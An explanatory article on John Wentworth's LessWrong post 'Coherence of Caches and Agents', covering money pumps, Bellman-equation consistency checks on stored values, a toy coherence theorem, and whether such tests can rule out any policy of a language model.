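# John Wentworth's "Coherence of Caches and Agents": Cached Value Estimates and Utility Maximisation

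## Coherence arguments and the origin of the post

John Wentworth's *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024) is a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum for rationality and AI safety, about what it means for an agent to be coherent. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a program, or perhaps a company. Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher who posts as johnswentworth, uses a deliberately simple model. His agent keeps a cache (a store of results already computed) containing estimates of how useful each situation is for some later goal. The agent is coherent when neighbouring estimates are consistent with one another in a particular way. If they are not, Wentworth argues, an agent that acts on them is not maximising any score over final outcomes. The post contributes to a long dispute about "coherence theorems", which some writers on AI risk have used to predict that very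 capable AI systems will behave as though they had one consistent goal.

### What a coherence argument is

A coherence argument derives a loss from a pattern in an agent's choices. *Coherence theorems*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia with much material on AI alignment, gives an example with pizza toppings. An agent locally prefers one topping to another if it takes the first when offered a slice of each. Suppose an agent locally prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion, and would pay a penny to switch from pineapple to onion.

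If the agent starts with a slice of pineapple pizza, it will pay a penny to switch to onion. It will then swap the onion for mushroom, and the mushroom for pineapple, at no charge. It now has the kind of slice it started with and one penny less. Because its preferences haven't changed, a trader can repeat the cycle until the agent runs out of pennies. Such a sequence is usually called a money pump.

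None of these preferences is wrong on its own, but if the agent had refused all the swaps, it would have ended up with the same slice and kept its penny. Its strategy is dominated, meaning that some available alternative is never worse and sometimes better by the agent's own preferences. The standard is the agent's own preferences because the argument has to apply to agents with any tastes, including tastes nobody else shares.

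Circular preferences can waste money even without a trader to exploit them, so the argument does not depend on anyone making such offers or on a victim who keeps accepting them. Arbital's example, taken from Steve Omohundro, is someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland. That person will waste a lot of money on taxis between the three cities. Wentworth makes the same point in his follow-up post, *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), where he argues that agents face choices constantly and that any strategy that is not dominated must be coherent, whether or not anyone is out to exploit the agent.

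Coherence arguments also cover behaviour other than circular preferences. The general claim is that an agent must be following a dominated strategy somewhere if its behaviour does not maximise expected utility under any combination of utility function and probabilities. A utility function gives every outcome a number, and an agent maximises expected utility when it picks the option with the highest average number, weighting each outcome by its probability.

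Arbital lists several quite different results in this family. In Dutch book arguments, an agent whose betting odds break the laws of probability will accept combinations of bets that are certain to lose, or turn down combinations that are certain to win. Wald's complete class theorem implies that, given a utility function, every undominated strategy for acting on observations matches the behaviour of an agent who starts with some probabilities over the possible worlds and updates them by Bayes's rule. Under the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent's choices between gambles maximise the expectation of some utility function if the agent ranks every pair of gambles or counts them equal, has no circular preferences, responds continuously to changes in probability, and keeps the same preference between two gambles when both acquire the same chance of some third outcome. This last theorem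 does not show that an agent which breaks the conditions is worse off. That requires a separate argument, and some critics deny that any theorem establishes it.

According to Arbital, coherence arguments matter for AI because whatever process makes a system very capable may also remove the self-defeating behaviour that humans can spot. If so, the system will look to humans as if it had consistent probabilities and a consistent utility function. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes a further inference, that coherence arguments make advanced AI likely to be goal-directed, meaning that it consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Rohin Shah and others reject this inference, and Grace defends a version of it.

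*Measuring coherence and goal directedness in RL policies*, a LessWrong post from April 2024, gives a rough estimate in a footnote of a 60% chance that AI disempowers humanity this century if transformative AI arrives and is goal-directed, and 30% if it arrives and is not. These figures are guesses, but the estimated risk doubles if the AI is goal-directed, and that term has no settled definition.

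### States, policies and values

A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment. For the pizza agent, the state is which slice it is holding. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's choice in every state at every time, including states it never reaches. A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is a model of choice over time in which the agent sees the whole state, and the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. How the pizza agent got the mushroom slice, for example, makes no difference to what it can do with the slice. In the deterministic MDPs of Wentworth's two posts, the current state and action determine the next state.

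*Terminal utility* is the score given to each state at the final time only. Suppose the pizza shop closes at nine, and an agent without circular tastes gets 3 points for holding an onion slice at that time, 2 for pineapple, and 1 for mushroom. A *value function* assigns a number to each state at each time, and the number is meant to be the best terminal utility reachable from there. Let the shop allow one move per step: keep the slice, swap mushroom for pineapple, or swap pineapple for onion. One step before closing, a mushroom slice has a value of 2, since pineapple is the best the agent can still get for it. Two steps before closing, its value is 3, since the agent has time to swap it for pineapple and then onion.

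A model can also attach payoffs to states or actions when they occur, as if the agent enjoyed a bite of every slice along the way. These payoffs are called *short-term utility*. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and payoff, usually call them rewards, and they call the function that assigns them a reward function. Whether coherence rules anything out depends on whether the model allows such payoffs.

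### The March 2024 exchange

That question came up in the comments on an earlier LessWrong post, *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* (dx26, 2024). Dylan Xu, Richard Ngo and Martín Soto wrote the post to replace the informal idea of a coherent AI with something measurable. It appeared on 18 March 2024 and came out of the Astra Fellowship, where Ngo was the mentor.

The natural first attempt is to call a policy coherent if it is optimal for some reward function. This fails, because every policy is optimal for some reward function: just reward the agent for whatever it does. Xu, Ngo and Soto therefore asked how readily a policy turns up among the optimal ones. Take an MDP with 10 states and 4 actions, the size they used in their experiments. A policy in their setting picks one action for each state and keeps to it at all times, so there are 4 to the power 10 policies, a little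 over a million. One way to draw a policy is blindly, giving each of the million the same chance. Another is to give every transition a random reward between −1 and 1, find the policies that are optimal for those rewards, and draw one of them. The coherence of a policy π is the ratio of the two probabilities:

C(π) = P(π | drawn through random rewards) / P(π | drawn blindly)

A policy has a coherence of 10 if the reward method produces it ten times as often as blind drawing does, and a coherence near 0 if it is optimal for hardly any of the possible reward functions.

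Estimating the ratio directly is hopeless because very few reward functions make any particular policy optimal, so the three authors trained a classifier. They mixed equal numbers of policies from both methods and had the classifier guess which method produced each one. If it gives probability *p* that a policy came from the reward method, the policy's coherence is *p*/(1 − *p*) by Bayes's theorem. A probability of 50% therefore gives a coherence of 1, and 90% gives 9. They ran this on about ten thousand randomly generated MDPs, in a variant where only some transitions carry a reward, as a stand-in for simpler goals. The most informative feature was how often the policy stays in the same state for ever. Policies that did this more often were more likely to have been drawn blindly.

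The result is a matter of degree and depends on how one draws the rewards. dx26 conceded that the model was "somewhat hacky and inelegant".

Wentworth proposed a different test in the comments, one that involves no sampling. Suppose an agent cares only about something in the far future. Then nothing at the next step matters for its own sake, and the value of a state is simply the best value the agent can move to:

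V(s) = max over actions a of E[V(s′)]

Here s′ is the state that follows s, and E is the average over the states that action a might lead to. This is a Bellman equation, the local rule that links values at successive times, in the special case with no payoff along the way. It holds whatever the long-term goal is, so one can check an agent's value function state by state, without knowing the agent's goal, to see how far the agent is set up to pursue any long-term goal. Wentworth added that the test extends to cases with less information. If the transition probabilities are unknown, one can ask whether any probabilities would make the values satisfy the equation. If there is only a policy, one can ask whether any value function consistent with that policy satisfies it.

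A reply defending the post objected to the last of these. The post begins with a policy and an MDP without rewards. According to the reply, some value function always fits both the policy and the Bellman equations in that setting, so testing whether one exists cannot rule out any policy.

Wentworth answered that this is true only if the equation contains a payoff at every step:

V(s) = max over actions a of ( r(s, a) + E[V(s′)] )

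The term r represents immediate payoff, not planning. If r is free to vary, any values can satisfy the equation, because one can choose payoffs that make up the difference. Without this term, some policies fail to satisfy the equation.

Wentworth's example has two states, A and B. In each, the agent can stay or move to the other, and either choice succeeds with certainty. The policy is to move every time. If the agent leaves A when it could have stayed, B must be worth more than A, and leaving B implies the reverse, so no assignment of values to the two states fits the policy. This is the circular pizza preference with only two toppings, and the inconsistency appears without the agent losing any money. The example also shows why a policy has to cover states the agent is not in. The agent is in only one state at a time, so the conflict is between what it does there and what it would have done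 in the other.

Wentworth himself pointed out one loophole. An agent that is indifferent between A and B may do anything, so equal values are compatible with every policy. He proposed closing the loophole by requiring that the values not be trivial.

The next reply granted the point and tried to turn it into a procedure. The first step is to draw a boundary around part of the MDP so that only the exits carry any reward, and to treat those exits as terminal states. The second is to check whether the policy always takes the shortest path to the exit it is heading for. The third is to look, for each pair of exits the policy ever uses, for a number *k* such that the policy goes to one of them unless the other is at least *k* steps nearer. The last is to check whether these comparisons rank all the exits. A policy may use different exits from different starting points and still pass, because several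 exits may be nearly as good as each other.

This is close to Wentworth's test but not the same. The number *k* makes sense for an agent that discounts rewards, valuing them less the later they come. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, as in the post's experiments, an exit worth twice as much as another is the better choice unless the other is at least seven steps nearer (0.9 to the power 7 is about 0.48). Under terminal utility with a fixed final time, a detour doesn't reduce the agent's utility as long as it still arrives before the end.

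Another comment in the thread raised a difficulty for the whole approach, since whether a policy counts as coherent depends on the environment. If an agent can never return to a state and only one path joins any two states, every policy is coherent. This is true of a language model as usually described, where a state is the text so far and an action adds the next token (a word or part of one).

The discussion influenced the fellowship's later work. *Measuring coherence and goal directedness in RL policies*, the sequel to the March post, credits Wentworth for the definition with zero immediate payoff and uses the idea in an experiment. Starting from near-optimal policies for a simulated taxi, the researchers changed about 70 to 80 actions at random, so that the taxi got stuck in loops and the policy was optimal for no value function. They expected their classifiers to rate the altered policies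 as less coherent, and reported that the classifiers did.

By then Wentworth had written up the idea himself. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* appeared on 2 April 2024, fifteen days after the March post. It does not mention the exchange, but the two are probably linked, because the Bellman equation without payoffs and the policy that goes in a circle appear in both. Wentworth says he wrote it because of "a lot of confusion about what coherence means for agents" and about what coherence theorems do and do not establish. The follow-up, *A simple toy coherence theorem*, appeared on the AI Alignment Forum on 2 August 2024 and proves a general result about which policies fail. Wentworth's interest in the subject predates all these posts. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he recalled being puzzled that financial markets do not maximise expected utility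 even though nobody can pump money from them.

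## How a store of values can be checked for consistency

*Coherence of Caches and Agents* starts with an example of a cache without an agent, in a short program that computes the Fibonacci numbers. The first two numbers are 1, and each later one is the sum of the two before it, so positions 0 to 6 hold 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13. To find the number at position 30, the program calls itself for positions 29 and 28, and each of those calls makes two more, for a total of about 2.7 million calls, nearly all of them repeats. If the program stores each result in a cache the first time it computes it, the cache needs only 31 entries.

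Suppose something overwrites position 6, so that positions 4, 5 and 6 hold 5, 8 and 11 instead of 5, 8 and 13. We can detect the error from these three entries, without recomputing the sequence, because 5 + 8 is not 11. We can't tell from that check alone which of the three is wrong. But the checks for positions 7 and 8 fail too, and position 6 is the only entry involved in all three failed checks.

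Wentworth calls a cache coherent when every small group of entries satisfies the relation it should. Computer scientists usually use the word more narrowly, for agreement between copies of the same data held by different processors. Wentworth's usage is closer to formal logic, where a proof preserves truth because each step does. Local checks can likewise establish that a whole cache is correct. If every Fibonacci check passes and the first two entries are 1, every entry is right. The starting entries matter as much as the checks, because a cache that begins 2, 1, 3, 4, 7, 11 passes every check but holds a different sequence.

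### The number game

The post's next example has an agent in it. The agent holds a whole number between 0 and 99 and has ten turns to change it. On each turn it picks one of four operations:

- double the number if it is divisible by 5, and otherwise leave it alone
- add 2
- subtract 1
- halve the number if it is even, and otherwise multiply it by 3 and add 1

An operation that would take the number below 0 or above 99 does nothing. Only the last number scores.

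Write u(n) for the terminal utility of finishing on n, and V(n, t) for the value of holding n at time t, where t runs from 0 to 10. The values follow from two rules:

V(n, 10) = u(n)

V(n, t) = max over the four operations f of V(f(n), t + 1), for t below 10

Without a cache, the agent would have to check a little over a million sequences of operations for each starting number. A cache covering every number at every time needs only 1,100 entries. The utility function supplies the 100 entries for the final time, and each of the others depends on at most four entries one step later.

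Take the number 23 at time 5. The four operations lead to 23, 25, 22 and 70, so five entries have to fit together:

V(23, 5) = max( V(23, 6), V(25, 6), V(22, 6), V(70, 6) )

If each final number is worth its own size, so that u(n) = n, the entries on the right are 88, 94, 80 and 78, so the entry on the left must be 94, the largest of these. The agent reaches 94 by adding 2 until it holds 31, then multiplying by 3 and adding 1. This is the Bellman equation that Wentworth proposed in the March exchange, without the averaging, because the game has no randomness.

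### Why the local checks are enough

If all 1,000 checks pass and the last hundred entries match the utilities, then every entry equals the best final score the agent can still reach. The agent reaches that score by always moving to the number whose entry for the next time is highest. The proof works backwards from the final time.

The claim is true by definition at time 10, because the game is over and the entry is the score. Now assume it is true at time t + 1, and consider an agent that holds n at time t. The agent has to move to one of at most four numbers, and by assumption, each number's entry at time t + 1 is the best score the agent can still get from there. The best score from n is therefore the highest of those entries, and the check guarantees that V(n, t) equals it. The agent gets that score by moving to the number with the highest entry at each step. So the claim is also true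 at time t, and repeating this argument proves it for every earlier time back to 0.

It also follows that no move raises the agent's value. A good move leaves it unchanged and a bad one lowers it, so the final score is the starting value minus all the drops.

The argument works only if the agent knows which number it holds. Wentworth points out in *A simple toy coherence theorem* that if the agent is unsure of its current state, a value for each state is no longer the right thing to store.

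### What one wrong entry does

Suppose the utility function is still u(n) = n, and an agent holds 98 at time 8 with two turns left. Adding 2 would overshoot, so the agent can change its number only by subtracting 1 or halving.

| Next number | Correct value at time 9 | Value after corruption |
|---|---|---|
| 98 (no change) | 98 | 98 |
| 97 (subtract 1) | 99 | 50 |
| 49 (halve) | 51 | 51 |

With the correct cache, an agent at 98 at time 8 moves down to 97, because from there it can add 2 and finish on 99. The value of 98 at time 8 is therefore 99. If something overwrites the entry for 97 at time 9 with 50, the agent stays at 98 and finishes there, one point lower than it could have.

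Three checks now fail. The entry for 97 at time 9 is 50, but it should be 99, the best final number reachable from there. The entry for 98 at time 8 is still 99, but the best entry it leads to is now 98. The entry for 95 at time 8 fails in the same way, and an agent that starts there loses two points. An agent that already holds 97 at time 9 loses nothing, because it chooses using the time-10 entries, which are intact. The bad entry hurts only agents that should pass through 97 but now avoid it.

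The number of failed checks doesn't reliably indicate how much damage an error does. If the program had computed the time-8 entries after the corruption, it would have used the false 50, and the checks at time 8 would pass. Only the check on 97 would fail, but the agent would make the same mistakes.

### The goal enters only at the last step

A different goal can change the five entries for 23 but not the required relation between them, which depends on where the four operations lead and not on what the agent wants. Suppose finishing on exactly 23 is worth one point and every other number is worth nothing. The four entries at time 6 are then 1, 1, 1 and 0, since an agent that holds 70 can't get to 23 in four turns. The entry at time 5 is 1, so the check still passes. In Wentworth's terms, the coherence conditions belong to the environment and the utility function is a boundary condition,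 like the two 1s at the start of the Fibonacci sequence.

*A simple toy coherence theorem* compares this independence from the goal to an electric field in a vacuum, and Wentworth concludes that "coherence is like vacuum equations for goals". The right arrangement of charges can produce any field, so one cannot rule out any field if charges might be anywhere. In a vacuum, away from the charges, the field must obey much stricter equations, so one can test it without knowing where the charges are.

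For the same reason, the checks can't detect a wrong goal. Suppose the final entry for 12 is 500 instead of 12, and the program then fills in the other entries by working backwards from the last step. Every check passes, and the agent heads for 12 whenever it can reach it.

### Values that fail the checks and still give the best choices

The proof shows that coherent values are sufficient for the best final score. Wentworth also calls coherence a necessary condition. He writes that if a system picks the action with the highest stored value and its values fail the checks, "the system doesn't maximize utility for any utility function over the end-state".

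A small change to the number game shows that this is too strong. Adding 5 to every time-9 entry in the correct cache for u(n) = n makes all the checks at times 8 and 9 fail, which is 200 of the 1,000 checks. Each time-9 entry is now 5 higher than the best final number within reach, and each time-8 entry is 5 lower than the best entry it leads to. But the agent still makes the same choices. At time 8 it compares time-9 entries with each other, and their order is the same because they have all gone up by the same amount. An agent that holds 98, for example, sees 103, 104 and 56 instead of 98, 99 and 51, and still moves to 97. At time 9 it compares final entries, which haven't changed. The agent therefore gets the best possible score from every number at every time.

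The agent uses its stored values only to rank the next states, so an error does harm only if it changes which state ranks highest. The false entry of 50 for 97 lost the agent points because it is less than 98. Any number above 98 would have been harmless, although only 99 passes the check.

The size of an entry does matter to an agent that compares entries for different times. If an agent holding 98 at time 8 can stop for a guaranteed score of 100, it should accept, because the best it can get by playing on is 99. The shifted cache shows 104 instead of 99, so the agent plays on and ends up a point worse off. Without the option to stop, adding 5 to every entry is harmless even if the operations have random results, because every average also rises by 5. Cubing every entry would be harmless in the original game but could change which choice looks best in a random one.

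A failed check proves that the stored numbers are not the scores they are supposed to be, but it doesn't prove that the agent chooses badly. Wentworth's August theorem avoids this problem because its proof computes the values from the terminal utility instead of using an agent's stored values. The April post also later turns from stored values to whether any coherent value function would fit an agent's choices. The shifted cache passes that test because the original cache fits all the choices made with the shifted one.

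Designers of learning systems sometimes break the Bellman equation on purpose. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) presents rules for updating stored values that widen the gap between the best action and the others, so that small errors in the estimates are less likely to change the choice. The paper proves that such rules can depart far from the Bellman equation and still lead to the best actions, and it reports strong results on 60 Atari games. The systems in the paper collect rewards along the way, unlike the agent in the number game.

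### Learned values

Few agents can fill in a complete table from the last step backwards. Wentworth's main example of an alternative is Q-learning, a method of reinforcement learning in which the system tries actions and keeps an estimate of how good each action is in each state. In a game with no payoff before the end, each step before the last changes one estimate as follows:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (highest estimate in the next state − old estimate)

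Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the learning speed, and the part in brackets is the amount by which the local check fails. If an estimate is 90, the best estimate in the next state is 99 and α is 0.1, the new estimate is 90.9. Q-learning repeats the check on the states it visits and corrects part of each discrepancy. Its estimates for states it seldom visits can stay wrong for a long time.

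When there are too many states for a table, a neural network computes the estimates. "Cache" is then a loose description, because the network calculates each estimate when it is needed instead of looking it up in a list of stored answers. Researchers on Bayesian reinforcement learning more often call this kind of computation *amortised*: most of the work is done during training, so each later estimate takes little computation. AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess, combines a trained network with search. The network condenses the results of past searches through possible moves. During play, a new search improves on the network's estimate, and the network is then trained on the improved result. The Bellman check still makes sense here, because one can compare the network's estimates for a state and its successors. Fixing an inconsistency is harder, because correcting one estimate in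 a network also changes others.

Wentworth suggests that people also do something qualitatively like Q-learning, in that they come to value things that have helped them reach their goals. Unlike a typical Q-learning system, they can also take a value directly from someone else. A person who hears that broccoli is healthy may start to value broccoli before it has done them any good. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* cites related evidence that people can assign value to a new outcome, and learn from it, without first associating it with an established reward.

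The comparison with Q-learning itself has less support. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, analysed seven datasets with 594 participants. In most of the experiments, people learned by trial and error which of three keys was right for each of two to six pictures. If people kept a running estimate of each key's value, a wrong answer would lower that key's estimate, and they would gradually stop repeating old mistakes. They did avoid old mistakes when there were few pictures. But in four of the five datasets that included sets of six, people learning six pictures seemed no better at avoiding a wrong key they had already tried than one they hadn't. The model that fitted best combined a short-lived working memory with a slowly formed habit of repeating earlier key presses, right or wrong.

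Collins leaves open the possibility that people also learn values but barely use them in this kind of task. The task also ends after a single key press, so it provides little evidence about whether people store values for the intermediate steps towards a distant goal. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) raise a related doubt about the usual assumption that a handful of gradually updated quantities can both summarise past rewards and drive later choices.

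### How learned values go wrong

The clearest example of an out-of-date value comes from a rat experiment described in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016). Rats learned to press a lever for food. The experimenter then paired the food with illness, away from the lever, and afterwards gave the rats the lever again. Moderately trained rats didn't press it, but extensively trained rats still did. On the usual interpretation, the extensively trained rats had a stored value for pressing the lever that no longer matched the value of the food, and they hadn't yet had the experience that would correct it. A local check is meant to detect this kind of mismatch, although food is a payoff in its own right rather than a score at the end of a game.

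A cache can also go out of date when the world changes, even if the agent's tastes do not. Gershman and colleagues cite a study in which most people missed half of the new shortcuts in a virtual maze after walking through it nine times. A shortcut adds a next state to the comparison, so values that were coherent before it opened may now fail the check. Relying on stored values can still be sensible, because planning each step afresh takes time and effort, and in many situations saving that effort matters more than occasionally missing a shortcut.

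Wentworth's example of a corrupted value is the meme, in the original sense of an idea that spreads by imitation. Many successful memes include the message that spreading the word about something is very important. Someone who absorbs that message will spread the word, even if this serves none of their final goals. Wentworth compares this to a virus that copies itself from one person's value function to another's.

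In the number game, a false value of this kind can't pass every check. If an entry is higher than the best score within reach, at least one check between that entry and the end of the game must fail, because the proof shows that an entry is correct if all those checks pass. People's lives have no fixed last turn, so this guarantee doesn't hold for them. Suppose two states lead only to each other, such as urging people to spread an idea and watching them do it, and both have a value of 100. Each value equals the best value that follows it, so both checks always pass, even though nothing outside the pair supports either value.

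Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, replied to the post that people fail to pursue distant goals coherently for reasons besides memes, one being that an experience can be pleasant or unpleasant right now. A person who values a good meal for its own sake may fail a check designed for terminal utility without making a mistake. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes argues more generally that people and AI systems can have preferences about both future states and other things.

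Byrnes's other point is that people learn their values together with a flawed and incomplete picture of the world. Suppose the agent in the number game doesn't know that it can subtract 1. It will store a value of 98 for holding 98 at time 8, and that entry is coherent by its own understanding of the rules. Only someone who knows the real rules can see that it should be 99. Byrnes cites Wentworth's earlier post *The Pointers Problem*, which describes a harder case. People value things as they appear in their own picture of the world, and some of those things may not exist. If someone wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, it is unclear which real state the value should be checked against.

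### A physical counterpart

In 2025 Matt Dellago commented on the post that people can often tell coherent from incoherent behaviour by watching, without knowing the goal. He conjectured that coherence largely coincides with thermodynamic efficiency. If so, behaviour that meets the local conditions should show few avoidable losses, while violations should appear as rework, backtracking and waste heat. Dellago's short note "Coherence as Purpose", which he describes as "riffing", sketches a way to measure this. One chooses a boundary and a period of time, tracks the energy that goes in, and counts as coherent whatever comes out as useful work or remains in a lasting store such as a charged battery.

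Wentworth agreed with the general idea, replied that the toy coherence theorem works through a simple version of it, and called the area ripe for more realistic theorems. But neither of his models includes energy, and in the number game backtracking doesn't always lower the score. An agent that holds 99 at time 7 can subtract 1 twice, then add 2, and end at 99. All the values along the way are 99, so every check passes and the agent gets the highest possible score despite making three pointless moves. This waste would count as incoherence only if the final score depended on what the agent had used up, for example on how much charge was left in its battery.

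## From stored values to choices

In the number game, the agent keeps a table of values and always moves to the highest one. Many agents keep no such table, or keep one that nobody can read. The last part of *Coherence of Caches and Agents* therefore uses only the agent's policy and considers whether any coherent value function would fit it.

Wentworth gives two versions of "fit", which differ only in how they treat ties. In both, the agent always takes an option with the highest value. The strict version requires it to pick at random among tied options, while the lenient version lets it break ties in any way. For the lenient version, Wentworth again has to exclude the trivial case in which all values are equal. The strict version doesn't need this exclusion for an agent that never chooses at random, because its best options can't be tied.

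The post applies both versions to an agent with circular preferences. If the agent has a cookie at time 1, it swaps it for a carrot. It swaps a carrot for a pizza, and a pizza for a cookie. Each time, it could have kept what it had. On the strict version, the values at time 2 would have to satisfy

V(cookie) > V(pizza) > V(carrot) > V(cookie)

Suppose an agent's choices among three foods, including a cookie, form a cycle. If choosing one food over another means that it has a strictly higher value, the cookie would have to be worth more than itself, so no value function fits. If the choice means only that the food's value is at least as high, a value function can fit, but it must give all three foods the same value.

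Circular preferences alone don't make the agent incoherent on the lenient version. Suppose there is also an apple, which the agent could swap for a cookie but always keeps. If the game ends at time 2, a value of 1 for the apple and 0 for the other foods fits every choice. The agent then counts as coherent, even though its preferences among the other three foods are still circular. Circular preferences rule out every nontrivial value function only if they connect everything the agent could end up with.

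The strict version has the opposite fault. Suppose an agent can walk home over a bridge or through a tunnel, and both lead only to its home. The two routes have the same value in a coherent value function, so the strict version requires the agent to choose between them at random. An agent that always takes the bridge fails the test, although it gets home every time.

Wentworth's August theorem uses the lenient version, in which a policy is coherent if it is optimal for some terminal utility that is not the same for all final states.

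### The August theorem

*A simple toy coherence theorem* keeps the main features of the number game: the agent sees the whole state, its actions have deterministic results, and only the final state counts toward the score. Under the theorem, some policies are incoherent, namely those whose inconsistent choices link all the final states together.

Some policies are incoherent. For example, suppose an agent can move from any state to any other at every step, but always stays where it is. It stays in state X when it could move to Y, so X must score at least as much as Y. It also stays in Y when it could move to X, so Y must score at least as much as X. The same holds for every pair of states, so they must all score the same.

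The rest of the proof traces inconsistent choices forward to the end of the game. For example, suppose an agent in the number game always subtracts 1, and that this policy is optimal for some terminal utility u.

1. **Opposite choices force equal values.** With one turn left, an agent holding 3 could keep it, but moves to 2. An agent holding 4 could halve it to get 2, but moves to 3. The policy chooses 2 over 3 in one case and 3 over 2 in the other, so u(2) = u(3).

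2. **The equality passes to the final states.** With two turns left, the policy makes the same two choices, so 2 and 3 must also have equal values with one turn left. Under an optimal policy, a state's value is the score the agent actually gets from there. From 2 the agent finishes on 1, and from 3 it finishes on 2, so u(1) = u(2).

3. **Equalities chain.** Since u(1) = u(2) and u(2) = u(3), all three numbers must score the same. The agent's other choices extend this group to every number from 0 to 97.

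4. **The remaining groups can be ranked.** The agent finishes on 98 only if it holds 99 with one turn left, when its only alternative is to keep 99. It never finishes on 99. Its choices therefore allow a utility of 2 for every number from 0 to 97, 1 for 98 and 0 for 99, and the policy is optimal for that utility.

The last step works for any policy that leaves at least two groups. We can number the groups so that the agent never passes up a higher-numbered group for a lower-numbered one, and use these numbers as the terminal utility. Changing a single move then never improves the final score, and we can show by working backwards from the last turn that no series of changes does either. If all the final states fall into one group, only a uniform utility fits and the policy is incoherent.

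The post defines an inconsistent preference too narrowly, as opposite choices between the same two options, like those between 2 and 3. The cookie agent never makes opposite choices, because it faces each pair of foods only once, yet all three foods must have equal values. Wentworth's proof deals with this in passing by treating any cycle as "another inconsistent preference". The theorem is correct if the definition includes cycles of every length.

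One way to include them is to draw arrows between final states. An arrow goes from X to Y if, in some state from which the agent's usual policy leads to X, one different move followed by that policy would lead to Y instead. The terminal utility of X must then be at least that of Y. A policy is incoherent exactly when one can follow arrows from every final state to every other.

### How easily a policy passes

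The agent that always subtracts 1 is coherent, but the only goal that fits its choices is to avoid finishing on 99 and perhaps 98. Many policies are coherent in the same way. If there is even one state that a policy never ends in, then scoring that final state 0 and every other final state 1 gives the policy the highest possible score from every starting point.

To fail in the number game, a policy must therefore be able to finish on all 100 numbers. The agent may hold any of 100 numbers before its last turn, so each must lead to a different final number. Wentworth's examples of failure all have this form: one agent stays put, one keeps moving between A and B, and one swaps three foods in a circle. If someone picked an operation at random for each number, two numbers would almost certainly lead to the same result. The policy could then never finish on some other number, so it would pass.

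So a pass is weak evidence that an agent has a goal in any ordinary sense. The number of groups is more informative. The agent that always subtracts 1 has three groups. An agent that always finishes as high as it can has 100, because scoring each number by its size fits all its choices, and no two numbers need the same score.

### Trees and language models

Inconsistent choices can arise only if different routes lead to the same options. Take an agent that writes two letters, each *a* or *b*. It starts with *a*, and after any letter it writes the other one. The state is the text so far. To find a terminal utility that fits, subtract one point for every move that breaks the agent's rule:

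| Finished text | Moves that break the rule | Terminal utility |
|---|---|---|
| ab | 0 | 0 |
| aa | 1 | −1 |
| ba | 1 | −1 |
| bb | 2 | −2 |

The agent does better by writing *b* after *a* and *a* after *b*. At the start, *a* leads to a score of 0 and *b* to −1 at best. Each choice the policy makes is the single best one, so the policy passes even the strict version. The same scoring works for any rule and any length of text, because the finished text shows every move. Mathematicians call this arrangement a tree because the routes branch but never rejoin.

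Now suppose the state is only the last letter. After *a* the agent chooses *b* over *a*, and after *b* it chooses *a* over *b*. The two final states must score the same, so the policy is incoherent. The agent behaves as before, and only the description of its situation has changed.

The earlier difficulty with language models comes from such a tree. In a comment on the April post, dx26 sketched an argument that every language model is coherent, without working out the mathematics, and called this result unsatisfying. Counting broken rules proves the result for a model that always picks the same token after the same text.

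Research on training language models commonly treats the text so far as the state. *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, does this and notes that rewards usually come only at the end of an answer. This matches Wentworth's condition that only the final state should be scored. His test still rules nothing out, because two texts that differ can never lead to the same later state.

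The counting argument doesn't cover language models that choose tokens partly at random, as most do. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) prove a related result that covers them in *From r to Q*. They use a "soft" standard of optimality, under which better tokens are more likely but no token is certain. By that standard, any language model is optimal for some reward function, though the function "may not be smooth or well-behaved". The result still bears on Wentworth's test in a tree, although it allows a reward for every token, which would normally make it irrelevant. The finished text contains every token, so one can add up the rewards and give the total at the end.

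A coarser state would let different routes reach the same state, but a language model's choice may then depend on more than that state. Suppose the model is editing a program, and the state is the current contents of the files. Two different conversations may lead to the same files, and the model may act differently after each because its output depends on the whole conversation. The theorem covers only policies that make a single choice in each state, so it would not apply. dx26 suggested taking the states from the model's own picture of the world, but expected this to become complicated quickly.

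In *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026) point to a similar problem in reinforcement learning systems that use neural networks. The states of an MDP must capture everything relevant from the past, but these systems construct their own states, which may never do so.

### States that record history

A commenter on the August post made the same point with an example about two doors. An agent can enter a building by the front door or the side door, and then go to either Prize Room A or Prize Room B. It chooses A if it came in by the front and B if it came in by the side. If the final state is just the room, these are opposite choices, and the two rooms must score the same. If the final state also records the door, there are four final states. Room A can then score more than Room B for an agent that used the front door, and less for one that used the side door,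 so the policy is coherent.

The example came from a commenter's question about whether the theorem could handle a goal that depends on the state at some intermediate time as well as the final one, perhaps by having later states record the earlier one. Wentworth replied that it could, and that the theorem also extends to occasional payoffs in general, as long as there is plenty of "empty space" without payoffs.

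Suppose the agent in the number game also gets a payoff at time 5 that depends on the number it holds then. A suitable payoff can account for any difference in its values at that time, so 100 of the 1,000 checks on its values can always be satisfied. The other 900 still apply, and the agent's choices can still be inconsistent in either half of the game.

Recording the time-5 number in every later state has a similar effect. An agent that holds 23 at time 7 may then act differently depending on what it held at time 5. But different sequences of moves can still lead to the same state. For example, subtracting 1 and then adding 2 gives the same number as adding 2 and then subtracting 1, unless one of the moves would leave the range. Every sequence leads to a different state only if the state records every move.

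Steven Byrnes argued in the comments that Wentworth had left out a condition. If the agent always starts in the same place and the routes form a tree, one can explain any path as the best way to reach wherever it ends. He also considered whether the real world is such a tree. In physics as usually understood, the exact state of the world at one time determines its state at any other, so no detail of the past is completely lost. A preference for never using one's little finger could then, in principle, be a preference about the exact movements of air molecules on 1 January 2050.

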